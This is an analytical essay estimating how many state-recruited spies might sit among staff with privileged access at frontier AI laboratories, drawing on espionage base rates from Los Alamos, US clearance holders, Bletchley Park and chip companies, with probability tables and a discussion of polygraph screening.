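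Inside the laboratory, scientists had much more freedom. They were working on problems that nobody had foreseen, and a chemist might have the answer to a physicist's question. Hawkins and colleagues describe free communication within the laboratory as indispensable. J. Robert Oppenheimer, its director, insisted on a weekly colloquium where the scientists could hear about one another's work. Scientific and administrative staff and their secretaries received the highest grade of badge. According to Carr, the rules let people leave safes open during working hours if someone authorized to read the contents was watching. This did not protect the contents from spies who were themselves authorized, such as Fuchs.

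Employees outside the scientific staff received only the information their work required, which limited some of the damage. Seborer could probably have described the firing circuit and the general idea of the bomb, but he would have known nothing about how to enrich uranium or produce plutonium. Greenglass was limited in the same way, yet he still gave the Soviets a physical piece of the triggering mechanism. Compartmentalization did much less to limit what Fuchs could betray, because his job was to understand how the parts worked together. Nobody can say whether Los Alamos would have finished a bomb in 1945 if Groves had also restricted what its scientists could share with each other.

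The background checks were a huge undertaking. Wellerstein notes that in 1942 the FBI was receiving 110,000 requests a month to check names for the military, all of which clerks had to look up on cards. The checks failed in different ways:

- **Hiskey:** The warning signs were known. Former professors told Army investigators that he was "an out-and-out Red", and the project employed him anyway.
- **Greenglass:** He had joined the Young Communist League with his wife in 1943, according to slides by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2020), and the Army chose him for his training as a machinist.
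- **Fuchs:** He had been a Communist activist in Germany, but he came with the British delegation, and the Americans relied on Britain's clearance.
- **Koval:** The GRU had trained him in Moscow and sent him to the United States under a cover story. The Army then drafted him and happened to assign him to Oak Ridge.

A ban on communists would have excluded several of these men. It would also have excluded many physicists who had belonged to the party before the war, most of whom never passed on anything. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* says the project could not be choosy about talent during a world war. It gives two further reasons for the failure. The FBI and Army intelligence shared responsibility for catching spies but were hostile to each other. Groves worried more about leaks that might reach Congress, which could have cut his budget, and later told a hearing that his security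 staff had concentrated more on indiscretion than on disloyalty.

When the Army found a suspect, it usually removed him quietly, since a trial would have drawn attention to the bomb. For example, it called Hiskey up for military service and sent him to a base in Canada near the Arctic Circle. But just before he left, he introduced Adams to another chemist on the project, John Chapin, who later said he had refused to help.

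Most of the Soviets' atomic spies were volunteers who believed in communism, an advantage few intelligence services have had since. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass worked at the same laboratory without knowing about one another's spying. No foreign government today has that kind of following among AI researchers. But some governments could threaten AI researchers' relatives, which is not how Moscow got its sources at Los Alamos. The Manhattan Project's rate could therefore be too high or too low for an AI laboratory. We can't tell which from a single project, so it helps to compare it with other secret programs.

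### How much time did the spies save?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. It was a copy of the American implosion bomb, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a nuclear chain reaction begins. OSTI estimates that spying brought the test forward by at least 12 to 18 months. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* cites estimates that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from the American project, which would mean that spying saved them two to three years.

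Michael Gordin, another historian, questions whether the spies saved any time. Soviet scientists feared that the FBI had planted false designs, and expected severe punishment if the test failed, so they laboriously checked and adapted everything they received. They also had the Smyth Report, the US government's official account of the project, which was published in August 1945 and described many of the project's methods. Gordin does accept that the stolen information spared the Soviets a great deal of uncertainty.

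*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* objects that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, and finds it plausible that espionage saved the Soviets two to three years. Their shortage of good uranium ore supports this. Their ore was good enough for making plutonium, but enriching it for a simpler uranium bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Plutonium works only in the much harder implosion design, which Fuchs and Hall gave them. Espionage seems most likely to have saved between one and three years, but all these figures are historians' judgments about how long the Soviets would have taken without it.

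Even if espionage sped up the Soviet bomb only slightly, the effects may have been large. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought that the Soviet bomb would deter the United States from intervening.

Some of the spies contributed more than others. After the *New York Times* suggested in 2020 that Seborer might have known more than the other three Los Alamos spies, Carr reviewed the laboratory's documents and disagreed. Carr and McGehee (2021) reach the same conclusion in *The fourth atomic spy* and consider Fuchs's information almost certainly the most useful. Yuli Khariton, one of the Soviet bomb's chief designers, suggested that Fuchs should get a medal. Hall mattered mainly because his reports confirmed Fuchs's information for scientists who suspected a trick. If Fuchs had been the only spy at Los Alamos, the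 laboratory's rate of compromise would have been a quarter of what it was, but Moscow would still have had most of the design.

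## What do other secret programs and industries suggest?

Los Alamos had about one known spy for every 950 people, but that figure comes from one laboratory during one war. The record for Americans with security clearances covers a much longer period, and their rate of known spying is more than a thousand times lower.

### Americans with security clearances

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 Americans who spied or tried to, using a database kept by PERSEREC, a Defense Department research center. Some never went to trial because they fled, died or made a deal, but the evidence against them was clear. When the 209 started, 138 held a security clearance, which is the US government's formal decision that it can trust somebody with classified information. Another 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown.

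The government had no precise count of clearance holders until 2010, when there were 4,266,091, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2011). Older estimates put the number at about 4.2 million in 1983 and 3.2 million in 1993. An average of 4 million is a reasonable guess for the whole period, though a weak one for the years before 1983. If one person holding a clearance for one year is a person-year, the calculation is:

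138 spies ÷ (4 million people × 69 years) = 0.5 spies per million person-years

That is 0.0005 per 1,000 person-years. If the average was only 3 million people, the rate rises to 0.0007.

The number of people spying at any one time is more useful to a laboratory, and Herbig's figures allow a rough estimate of it. Of the 209, the authorities intercepted 54 before they passed anything on. Another 38 spied for less than a year, 61 for between one and five years, and 56 for longer. If these last three groups averaged six months, three years and ten years, they spied for about 760 years in total. That means about 11 known spies were active at a time, perhaps seven of them with clearances. Seven in 4 million is less than a two-thousandth of the 0.5 percent that Dean assumes for AI laboratories.

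The rate is far below the one at Los Alamos partly because most clearance holders know nothing a foreign government would pay much for. In 2019 about 1.3 million of the 4.2 million people with clearances had no current access to secrets and held clearances in case they needed access later, according to ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). But the rate seems to be only about twice as high among the most trusted people. Ninety-five of Herbig's spies had Top Secret clearances or higher, and about 1.4 million people held these in 2010. If that number had been the same since 1947, the rate for this group would be about one per million person-years.

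The Soviet Union also concentrated its espionage on the atomic bomb, whereas the clearance figures cover every military base and supply office. The database leaves out the years when Moscow had the most American volunteers. An earlier report in the series, Herbig and Wiskoff's *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens* (2002), put cases from the Second World War in a separate database and excluded cases from the late 1940s that resembled them.

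Historians also know more about the 1940s, from the decrypted Soviet cables and the notes from the KGB archive. Herbig works from public sources and has no doubt that further cases remain secret or undiscovered. Missing cases can't explain the whole gap, though. If investigators had found only one spy in ten, the true rate would still be five per million person-years, compared with a known rate closer to 900 at Los Alamos.

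Counting only those with privileged access would miss people like the 62 without clearances. Twenty-one of them worked with an accomplice who had a clearance. Gwendolyn Myers, for example, had an office job at a Washington bank and helped her husband spy for Cuba by typing up documents and notes he brought home from the State Department. Ten others had lost their access and relied on what they remembered. Robert Hoffman, a retired submarine specialist, wrote reports from memory for FBI agents posing as Russians.

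### Bletchley Park and two better-kept secrets

At Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking center, John Cairncross is the only staff member generally accepted to have spied for Moscow. He worked there for about a year from 1942 and smuggled out decrypted German messages, some of which helped the Red Army prepare for the battle of Kursk. Bletchley and its outstations had about 9,000 staff at their peak in January 1945, so the rate was 0.11 spies per 1,000 people, a tenth of the rate at Los Alamos.

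Moscow could also learn what Bletchley produced from Kim Philby and Anthony Blunt, two more Soviet agents, who worked for British intelligence services that received some of its output. A count of the codebreakers alone would have missed both men, just as a count of a laboratory's employees misses the outside evaluators who read its research.

Some secret programs have no known spy. At the height of the work, about 1,000 people at Perkin-Elmer in Danbury, Connecticut, built the cameras for Hexagon, an American spy satellite that flew from 1971 to 1986. They kept quiet until the government declassified the program in 2011, and no spy among them has come to light. This is encouraging, but 1,000 people are too few to establish that the rate of spying was very low. If an average of three in every 1,000 such workers were spies, a group that size would still contain none about 5 percent of the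 time. A careful spy could also have escaped notice.

GCHQ, the British agency that succeeded Bletchley, kept a secret that more closely resembles an algorithmic insight. In 1973 one of its mathematicians, Clifford Cocks, worked out a practical form of public-key cryptography, which lets people send each other coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The idea fits on a page, yet GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, and there is no public evidence that anyone leaked it. The secrecy had lost its purpose in 1977, when three researchers at MIT published the same method after finding it independently.

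### Chip companies

Companies that make chips or chipmaking machines resemble AI laboratories more than a wartime codebreaking center does. They hire internationally, their engineers can resign and join a rival, and China badly wants what they know. Most of their known insider cases involve engineers changing jobs.

**ASML**, a Dutch company with about 44,000 employees, makes the machines that print circuits onto chips. A few employees at its Californian subsidiary took software secrets to XTAL, a start-up. Some were Chinese citizens, but in 2019 ASML rejected talk of a national conspiracy and said they had wanted to enrich themselves. In 2023 it disclosed that a former employee in China had taken technical data. The clearest link to a state came in 2025, when a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML to three years in prison for passing chip technology to Russia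 in breach of sanctions. He reportedly had contact with the FSB, Russia's security service.

**Samsung** has about 125,000 employees in South Korea. In 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former manager to seven years for leaking memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese company founded with money from the city of Hefei. That December, prosecutors charged ten more people over leaks to CXMT. They said one of them had copied hundreds of production steps by hand, which software that monitors large file transfers would not have detected.

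**SK Hynix**, another South Korean memory maker, has more than 30,000 employees. A Chinese employee there printed thousands of pages before she left for Huawei, and in 2024 a court sentenced her to 18 months in prison. **TSMC** in Taiwan has more than 80,000 employees. In 2025, prosecutors charged two of its engineers and a former colleague over secrets of its most advanced manufacturing process. The former colleague had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier that wanted to sell TSMC more equipment. Prosecutors used Taiwan's national security law, although no hostile state was involved.

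The four companies employ about 280,000 people, so even 100 thieves would be fewer than 0.4 per 1,000 employees. Very few of the known thieves had any contact with an intelligence service. A company such as CXMT makes it harder to distinguish state espionage from commercial theft, because it is partly state-owned and can offer an engineer an ordinary job.

Intelligence services do sometimes run insiders in industry directly. The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018) describes the American indictment of ten Chinese intelligence officers and hackers over the theft of jet-engine technology from French and American companies between 2010 and 2015. According to the indictment, an intelligence officer had an employee of the French company infect its network with malicious software. The employee worked in the company's Suzhou office, far from headquarters, as in the ASML case.

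### The rates on one scale

The table compares these groups. Its person-years are rough because they are based on the assumption that the staff of Los Alamos, Bletchley and ASML grew evenly. Another assumption is that people keep a clearance for ten years on average, which implies that about 28 million have held one since 1947. ASML's single case is the Russian engineer. The last row uses a Cato Institute count of 1,485 people convicted of espionage or related offenses in the United States over 30 years.

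| Group | Known cases | People | Per 1,000 people | Per 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1943–45 | 4 | 3,800 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Bletchley Park, 1939–45 | 1 | 9,000 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Hexagon camera factory | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| ASML, 2015–24 | 1 | 44,000 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| US clearance holders, 1947–2015 | 138 | 28 million | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Everyone in the US, 1990–2019 | 1,485 | Whole population | Not calculated | 0.00015 |

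Apart from the Hexagon factory, the rate falls as the group gets larger and its average member knows less. The rates depend heavily on how many people in each group had something worth stealing and how hard somebody tried to get it, so they can't be used to estimate a natural rate of betrayal.

### How long can a large group keep a secret?

Even a low annual rate adds up. The political scientist Scott Sagan makes this point in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*: an insider threat is improbable on any given day but probable over a long enough period. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to turn this into a formula. He wanted to know whether thousands of people could hide something like a faked moon landing. For a group of constant size, the chance that the secret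 is out after t years is:

L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that each of them exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. Each person has a 1 − p chance of keeping the secret for a year, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this last figure as the average number of leaks per year, and the rest of the formula converts it into a chance of exposure over t years.

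Grimes estimated p from three real secrets that were exposed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and worked backward to p.

| Secret | People | Years until exposure | p, per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
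| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest value to favor the conspirators as much as possible. Even so, the chance of exposure stays at or below 5 percent only if no more than 2,531 people keep the secret for five years, 1,257 for ten years, or 125 for a century.

Readers soon found that the original formula was wrong for groups that shrink as their members die. It produced curves on which the chance that a secret had already come out went down over time. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), the economist Richard Tol pointed out that statistical models for changing risks had existed since 1972. Grimes published a *Correction* (2016) that adds up the risk year by year. It leaves the results for groups of constant size unchanged, and Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses the corrected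 version with essentially the same p. The corrected formula still has a smaller flaw. It treats a probability as a rate, so its leak rate can't exceed one a year, and a group of any size, even all of humanity, would have at least a 37 percent chance of keeping a secret for a year.

The values of p are a bigger problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three secrets were exposed, which makes p too high if others never came out. The numbers of people are also unreliable. The 30,000 people counted for PRISM are the entire staff of the National Security Agency, and if only 300 knew about the program, p would be 100 times higher. Grimes counts the Tuskegee study only from 1947, when doctors had penicillin and withheld it, but Hagen argues that the study was unethical from its start in 1932. Counting 40 years instead of 25 would lower p to about 2.6 per million,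 below the value Grimes calls the best case.

For an AI laboratory with 2,000 people, Grimes's lowest and highest values give a 0.8 percent and a 32 percent chance of exposure in one year. That range is too wide to be much help, and the model may not measure the right kind of leak.

### Telling the world and telling Moscow

Grimes's model is about secrets that become public. Each of his three examples involved wrongdoing, and the people who revealed them wanted the wrongdoing to stop. Nobody has that reason to tell a journalist about a better way to clean training data. An employee who sells the method and the person who buys it both want as few people as possible to know.

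The public is also harder to convince than an intelligence service. Hagen notes that Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, and two National Security Agency employees had described parts of the agency's mass surveillance years before Snowden, without much effect. Snowden had documents to support his claims. An intelligence service doesn't have to persuade anyone outside its own government, and it can test a tip about a training method by running the experiment.

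Bletchley's work stayed secret from the British public long after the Soviet Union knew about it. One employee was enough to give Moscow its decrypts during the war, while thousands of others kept the secret from their own families for decades. The public learned about the work only in 1974, when a former officer published a book about it. Grimes's lowest leak rate gives 9,000 people a 35 percent chance of keeping a secret for the 29 years after the war, so their silence was impressive but plausible. His highest rate gives them practically no chance, so it can't apply to Bletchley.

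A lack of public leaks from an AI laboratory is therefore weak evidence that nothing has reached a foreign state. Frequent leaks to the press don't prove that something has, because employees who gossip with reporters may have different motives from those who would work for an intelligence service.

### Which comparison fits an AI laboratory?

The rival's interest matters most because it best explains why Los Alamos and the clearance holders differ so much. According to *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025), by INSA, an association of intelligence professionals, foreign adversaries aggressively target American organizations working on AI. A frontier laboratory's secrets are also concentrated among a few thousand people. In both respects, the laboratory resembles Los Alamos much more than it resembles the millions of people with clearances.

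The motives of past spies apply less well to AI laboratories. The best spies at Los Alamos believed in communism and volunteered to spy. Among the Americans in Herbig's data who began spying after 1990, money was a motive for 28 percent and divided loyalties for 22 percent. High pay at AI laboratories makes money less tempting but doesn't reduce divided loyalties.

Herbig counts only American citizens, so the chip companies are a better comparison for an AI laboratory with international staff. Nationality is still a poor way to identify spies. Of the 1,485 people the Cato Institute counted, 583 were born in the United States and 184 came from China.

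Differences in vetting and penalties suggest a higher rate of espionage at laboratories than among clearance holders. The government investigates people before it clears them and checks them again later, but a private employer can do only some of this. Spies with clearances also risk far longer sentences. Hoffman received 30 years for trying to sell submarine secrets to what he thought was Russia, while Linwei Ding received less than one year for stealing from Google.

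An engineer at a chip company or an AI laboratory can move to a foreign competitor and take much of what she knows with her, often legally, whereas a Los Alamos physicist could not resign and take a job in Moscow. Open hiring may reduce the number of spies, since a state that can hire people has less need to recruit them in secret.

No group in the table matches an AI laboratory on every point. The rate for clearance holders is much too low for a starting estimate, because it averages over millions of people whom no intelligence service would bother to approach. The chip companies are the best guide to ordinary theft, but a source who never changed jobs could easily be missing from their records. Los Alamos is the closest match for a small group holding a secret that a powerful state badly wants, even though the belief that motivated most of its spies has largely disappeared.

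## How likely is it that a group of a given size contains a spy?

Dean's forecast starts from one spy in every 200 people, nearly five times the known rate at Los Alamos. If N people at a laboratory have privileged access, and the prevalence p is the share of them who are compromised at a given time, the expected number of spies is p × N. At a prevalence of 0.5 percent, a group of 200 has one spy on average.

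An average of one doesn't mean that every such group has exactly one. Each person has a 1 − p chance of not being a spy. If one person's chance has nothing to do with another's, the chance that all N are loyal is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, and the rest is the chance of at least one spy:

P(at least one spy) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 200 people independently has a 0.5 percent chance of being a spy, the chance that the group contains no spies is 0.995^200, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. The chance of exactly one is 37 percent, of exactly two 18 percent, and of three or more 8 percent.

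| Prevalence | 100 people | 200 people | 1,000 people | 2,000 people | Largest group with a chance under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 18% | 1,053 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 18% | 63% | 86% | 105 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 63% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% | 21 |
| 1% | 63% | 87% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 10 |

When the expected number of spies in a group is well below one, the chance that the group contains a spy is almost equal to that number, so halving the group roughly halves the chance. Once the expected number passes about three, the chance is above 95 percent and changes little as the group grows. If each person has a 0.5 percent chance of being a spy, a company that cuts access from 2,000 people to 1,000 is still almost certain to have a spy, but it has five on average instead of ten. For a large group, the expected number is therefore more useful than the chance.

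### The forecast's spies

Dean counts employees with privileged access as compromised if they are actively leaking to the other side, willingly or under coercion. In Dean's forecast, about 0.5 percent of such employees at the leading American company are compromised at the start, and the share peaks at 1 percent in 2026 as national security services pay more attention to AI. Using the forecast's headcounts, that is about 5 people out of 1,000 in 2024 and about 20 out of 2,000 in 2026. Dean gives no calculation for the doubling. After 2026, stronger recruitment efforts and tighter control of employees roughly cancel out, until the controls outweigh the recruitment. The last Chinese source stays in place until August 2027. American sources at the leading Chinese company also peak at 1 percent, and the last of them is gone by May 2027.

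The scenario that these numbers support, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), is more dramatic. In January 2027 it has "legions" of Chinese spies at the company, meaning about 20 people. In May the government requires security clearances, and only one spy is left, who isn't a Chinese national. Wiretaps on employees catch this person in August. In Dean's supplement, the spy instead loses access when the company cuts the privileged group from 200 people to 100.

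With these numbers, the clearances achieve surprisingly little. If a company with 20 spies among 2,000 people kept 200 people at random, two spies would remain on average, with a 39 percent chance of one or none. In the forecast, one remains. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from shrinking the group, and the vetting removes about one more spy than random selection would.

Dean supports the one remaining base rate with an anonymous poll of security professionals at AI security workshops. One question concerned a spy or coerced person among 200 heavily scrutinized employees. Dean's caption gives no percentages or number of respondents. Dean writes that there was "some indication" that the American side was more likely to have foreign spies, and that even a spy among the 200 was "plausible". That wording fits a wide range of rates. If respondents typically put the chance at 20 percent,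 the formula implies a prevalence of 0.11 percent; at 50 percent, it implies 0.35 percent; and at 80 percent, 0.8 percent. The respondents had no count of real spies at AI companies to draw on, so the poll records professional intuition and can't independently confirm the base rate.

### What other base rates would give

The next table applies the formula to the forecast's rate and to rates from earlier programs. For clearance holders, it uses the rough estimate of seven known spies active at any one time among 4 million people.

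| Where the rate comes from | Prevalence | Chance among 200 people | Chance among 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| US clearance holders | 0.00018% | 0.035% | 0.35% |
| Bletchley Park | 0.011% | 2.2% | 20% |
| Los Alamos in 1945 | 0.11% | 19% | 88% |
| The Manhattan Project's top 1,000 scientists, early 1945 | 0.2% | 33% | 98% |
| The forecast's starting rate | 0.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| The forecast's peak | 1% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

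For 200 people, the probability in the last row is about 2,500 times the probability in the first. The result for 2,000 people is less sensitive to the assumed prevalence than it looks. A group that size is more likely than not to contain a spy at any prevalence above 0.035 percent, which is a third of the known rate at Los Alamos. If a frontier laboratory is even roughly comparable to Los Alamos, such a group probably contains at least one. For 200 people the threshold is 0.35 percent, higher than any rate the known Los Alamos cases support, so the claim that a locked-down laboratory would still have a spy depends on the exact prevalence.

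A forecaster who is unsure how common spies are should be less confident that a group contains one than the average prevalence suggests. Suppose the forecaster thinks the true prevalence is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 1 percent. In a group of 200 people, the probability of at least one spy is 2 percent in the first case and 87 percent in the second, which averages to 44 percent. Putting the average prevalence of 0.505 percent into the formula instead gives 64 percent, which is too high.

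### Reasons to go above 0.5 percent

The historical rates include only known spies. If historians had missed as many spies at Los Alamos as they found, the rate there would be 0.21 percent. The rate would reach 0.5 percent if they had missed about 15.

AI companies also started with weaker defenses than a fenced wartime laboratory. *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, criticized the laboratories for comparing their security with that of "random tech startups" instead of key defense projects. Security has improved since, but someone recruited in 2024 may still work there. According to Delaney and colleagues, even leading developers acknowledge that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service. This is a good reason to expect that a spy would succeed, but weaker evidence that there are many spies, because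 a company can be vulnerable to a method that few people are using against it.

Companies may also get little warning. Gekker and colleagues point out that a company without proper vetting arrangements can't receive classified threat intelligence, some of which might concern its own staff. Their July 2026 agenda also cites Linwei Ding as having stolen secrets to benefit China. The judge acquitted him of that part of the charge a month later, which weakens one of the few concrete cases behind the higher estimates.

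Intelligence services have no obvious reason to lose interest. Mulligan (2026), a former case officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, that human intelligence will still matter in an age of AI. Dean counts only sources working for the opposing side, which in the forecast means China, but in *AI 2027* Russian spies also routinely steal algorithmic secrets. To know whether any foreign state has a source inside, a laboratory would also have to count sources working for Russia and for friendlier governments.

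### Reasons to go below it

Sympathy for communism motivated much of the spying behind the historical rates closest to 0.5 percent, and no foreign government has a comparable following among AI researchers today.

A state can also get much of what it wants without an insider. Defense One (2026) reports an advisory that accused Chinese companies, including Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since 2024, probably with their government's knowledge. The companies reached variants of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hid who was asking. The US government's April 2026 accusation of "industrial-scale" campaigns by China also centered on this kind of extraction, known as distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI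 secrets* (2026) cites one insider case, Ding's, from 2024. Distillation doesn't reveal how a company trained its model, so it can't replace a good source, but it makes one less valuable.

An intelligence service would also probably have little use for 20 sources in one company. Each source needs a handler, and each one who gets caught may lead investigators to others or cause the company to tighten access for everyone. Klaus Fuchs alone gave Moscow most of the bomb's design. A second well-placed source can check the first, as Theodore Hall did for Fuchs, and a third may cover a different team, but a tenth adds little except risk. This argument applies mainly to large groups, so it casts more doubt on 20 spies among 2,000 people than on one among 200.

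On balance, 0.1 to 0.3 percent is still a better starting point than the peak of 1 percent, because the Manhattan Project's known cases support it and no historical case supports the peak. The whole range is still a guess for an AI laboratory, but at those rates a group of 2,000 people would contain 2 to 6 spies on average, and a group of 200 would have an 18 to 45 percent chance of containing at least one.

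### People are not lottery tickets

The formula assumes that spies occur independently of one another, but they sometimes come in groups, as Oscar Seborer and his brothers did. In a company of 1,000 people with five expected spies, the chance of at least one is 99.3 percent if the spies are independent. If they come only in rings of five, the company has one ring on average, and the chance that it has any spies falls to about 63 percent. The expected number of spies is still five, but a company that has any spies now has at least five.

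Targeting has a larger effect. Intelligence services don't choose employees at random, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe agents who track and approach particular ones. Suppose 100 core researchers and 100 support staff have privileged access. Each researcher has a 0.8 percent chance of being compromised, and each member of the support staff has a 0.2 percent chance. If the company removes the support staff's access and applies the average rate of 0.5 percent to the researchers, it will expect the chance of a spy to drop from 63 to 39 percent. The chance drops only to 55 percent, because the researchers' rate is above the average.

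| Situation | Expected spies | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 people | 1.0 | 63% |
| 100 people, as the simple formula predicts | 0.5 | 39% |
| 100 core researchers, at their real rate | 0.8 | 55% |
| 100 core researchers, after the service moves its effort to them | 1.0 | 63% |

The third row shows the result if nothing else changes. The company has removed half of the people but only a fifth of the expected spies. In the last row, the service stops targeting support staff and directs the same total effort at the researchers, whose rate rises to 1 percent, so halving the group does not change the chance that it contains a spy.

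The most capable attacker in RAND's classification has 1,000 specialists and $1 billion, which it could concentrate on a small group. Spread across 2,000 employees, those resources come to one specialist for every two people and $500,000 per person. Across 100 employees, they come to ten specialists and $10 million per person, enough for an intelligence service to study each employee's debts, relatives and resentments.

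A larger budget cannot recruit people who would refuse every offer and resist every threat, however. If only 1 percent of employees could be bribed or coerced at all, a group of 2,000 would contain about 20 such people for a service to find. A group of 100 would contain one on average, with a 37 percent chance of containing none. That smaller pool of recruitable people is the best reason to think that cutting access reduces the number of spies, even against an opponent who responds. Dean's assumption that recruitment and lockdown cancel out lies between these extremes, because the rate stays the same and the number of spies falls in proportion to the headcount.

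Planted agents complicate this further, because they try to be in whatever group remains. If a company had two planted agents among 2,000 employees and kept 200 people at random, there would be a 19 percent chance that at least one agent stayed. If each agent had become valuable enough to have an even chance of staying, that figure would rise to 75 percent. A company tends to keep the people its research depends on, which is why Fuchs would have survived almost any cut at Los Alamos.

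### A snapshot and a year

Prevalence describes one moment. Many historical figures instead give the number of new spies per person per year, which statisticians call a hazard rate. In a stable group, the two are connected by a simple rule:

prevalence ≈ yearly rate of new compromise × average number of years a source stays active

For Americans with clearances, the rate was about 0.5 new spies per million people a year. The spies in Herbig's database were active for about 3.6 years on average, which gives a prevalence of 1.8 per million. Using the yearly rate in the formula instead of the prevalence would underestimate the chance that a group contains a spy on a given day by a factor of more than three.

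Turnover adds another way in. Consider a group of 200 people in which:

- each serving employee has a 0.2 percent chance of becoming compromised in a given year, which gives 0.4 new sources a year;
- 40 people leave each year, and 0.25 percent of their replacements are already compromised when they arrive, which gives another 0.1;
- a source stays active for two years on average before leaving, stopping or getting caught.

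That means the group gains an average of one new spy every two years. Each lasts two years, so the group has one spy at a time on average, a prevalence of 0.5 percent. On any given day, the chance that it has at least one is 63 percent. The chance that a new spy appears is 39 percent within a year and 92 percent within five years, even if the company removes every existing spy at the start.

Fast growth can make the percentage of employees who are spies misleading. If a company with five spies among 1,000 employees hires 2,000 loyal people, the percentage falls from 0.5 to 0.17, but the company still has five spies. If 0.5 percent of the new hires were planted instead, it would have 15. Anthropic tripled its staff within a year, so its percentage today may depend more on whom it hired recently than on which of its 2024 employees were recruited as spies.

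### Checking the forecast

There is no publicly confirmed case of a state running a source inside a frontier laboratory. If prosecutors showed that Abdulrahman Alfozan had worked for Saudi Arabia, his case would be the first, but it wouldn't count toward a forecast about China.

The forecast has about 5 spies in 2024 and 20 in 2026. With 12 in 2025, that makes 37 years of spying. If each spy had a 5 percent chance of public exposure per year, the chance that none would be exposed is 15 percent. With a fifth as many spies, it would be 68 percent. Someone who initially thought the two sets of numbers equally likely should now favor the lower one by more than four to one. But if the yearly chance of exposure is only 1 percent, the chances of no exposures are 69 and 93 percent, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence for the lower numbers. The most valuable spies are the least likely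 to be exposed, so the 1 percent rate may well be closer to the truth for them.

AI Futures Project has since changed its mind about the timing in its April 2025 forecast. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. It calculates that, at that pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027, before adjusting for slower growth in computing power and staff. If the rest of the forecast slowed by the same factor, the last spy would be removed in about November 2028 instead of August 2027. Espionage needn't keep pace with AI research, and the grading covered only the first year. But if the lockdown comes later, the larger group, with more spies in it, also lasts longer, and a foreign state gets more months of reports.

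The spy rates appear unchanged. The AI Futures Project's blog lists several updates to its timelines between December 2025 and October 2026, and Dean has co-written posts on Chinese chipmaking and on regulating American developers, but none of the listed titles refers to a new security forecast. The group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 and is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In an online exchange about the original forecast, readers and authors argued over whether China would manage to steal a second model, but did not dispute the estimate of 0.5 percent.

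## Can screening and monitoring find the spy?

At the forecast's starting rate of 0.5 percent, a laboratory where 1,000 people have privileged access has five spies and 995 loyal employees. Finding the five means screening all 1,000, and because loyal employees outnumber spies 199 to one, even a fairly accurate test flags mostly innocent people.

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner judges from the charts whether the answers were true. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of the polygraph tests that the US government uses to screen staff at its nuclear laboratories, uses an example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The test in the example has an accuracy index of 0.90, which means it would rate a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen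 truthful person 90 percent of the time.

The agency still has to decide how suspicious a chart must look before the person fails. A sensitive setting, which fails people on weaker signs of deception, catches 80 percent of the spies but fails 16 percent of the innocent. A strict setting, which requires stronger signs, fails only 0.4 percent of the innocent but catches just 20 percent of the spies. The last two rows of the table apply these rates to the AI laboratory.

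| Group | Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Innocent share of those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employees, 10 spies | Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 employees, 10 spies | Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 95% |
| 1,000 employees, 5 spies | Sensitive | 4 | 1 | 159 | 97.5% |
| 1,000 employees, 5 spies | Strict | 1 | 4 | 4 | 80% |

If p is the prevalence, s the share of spies the test catches, and f the share of innocent people it wrongly flags, the last column is:

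innocent share = (1 − p) × f ÷ [(1 − p) × f + p × s]

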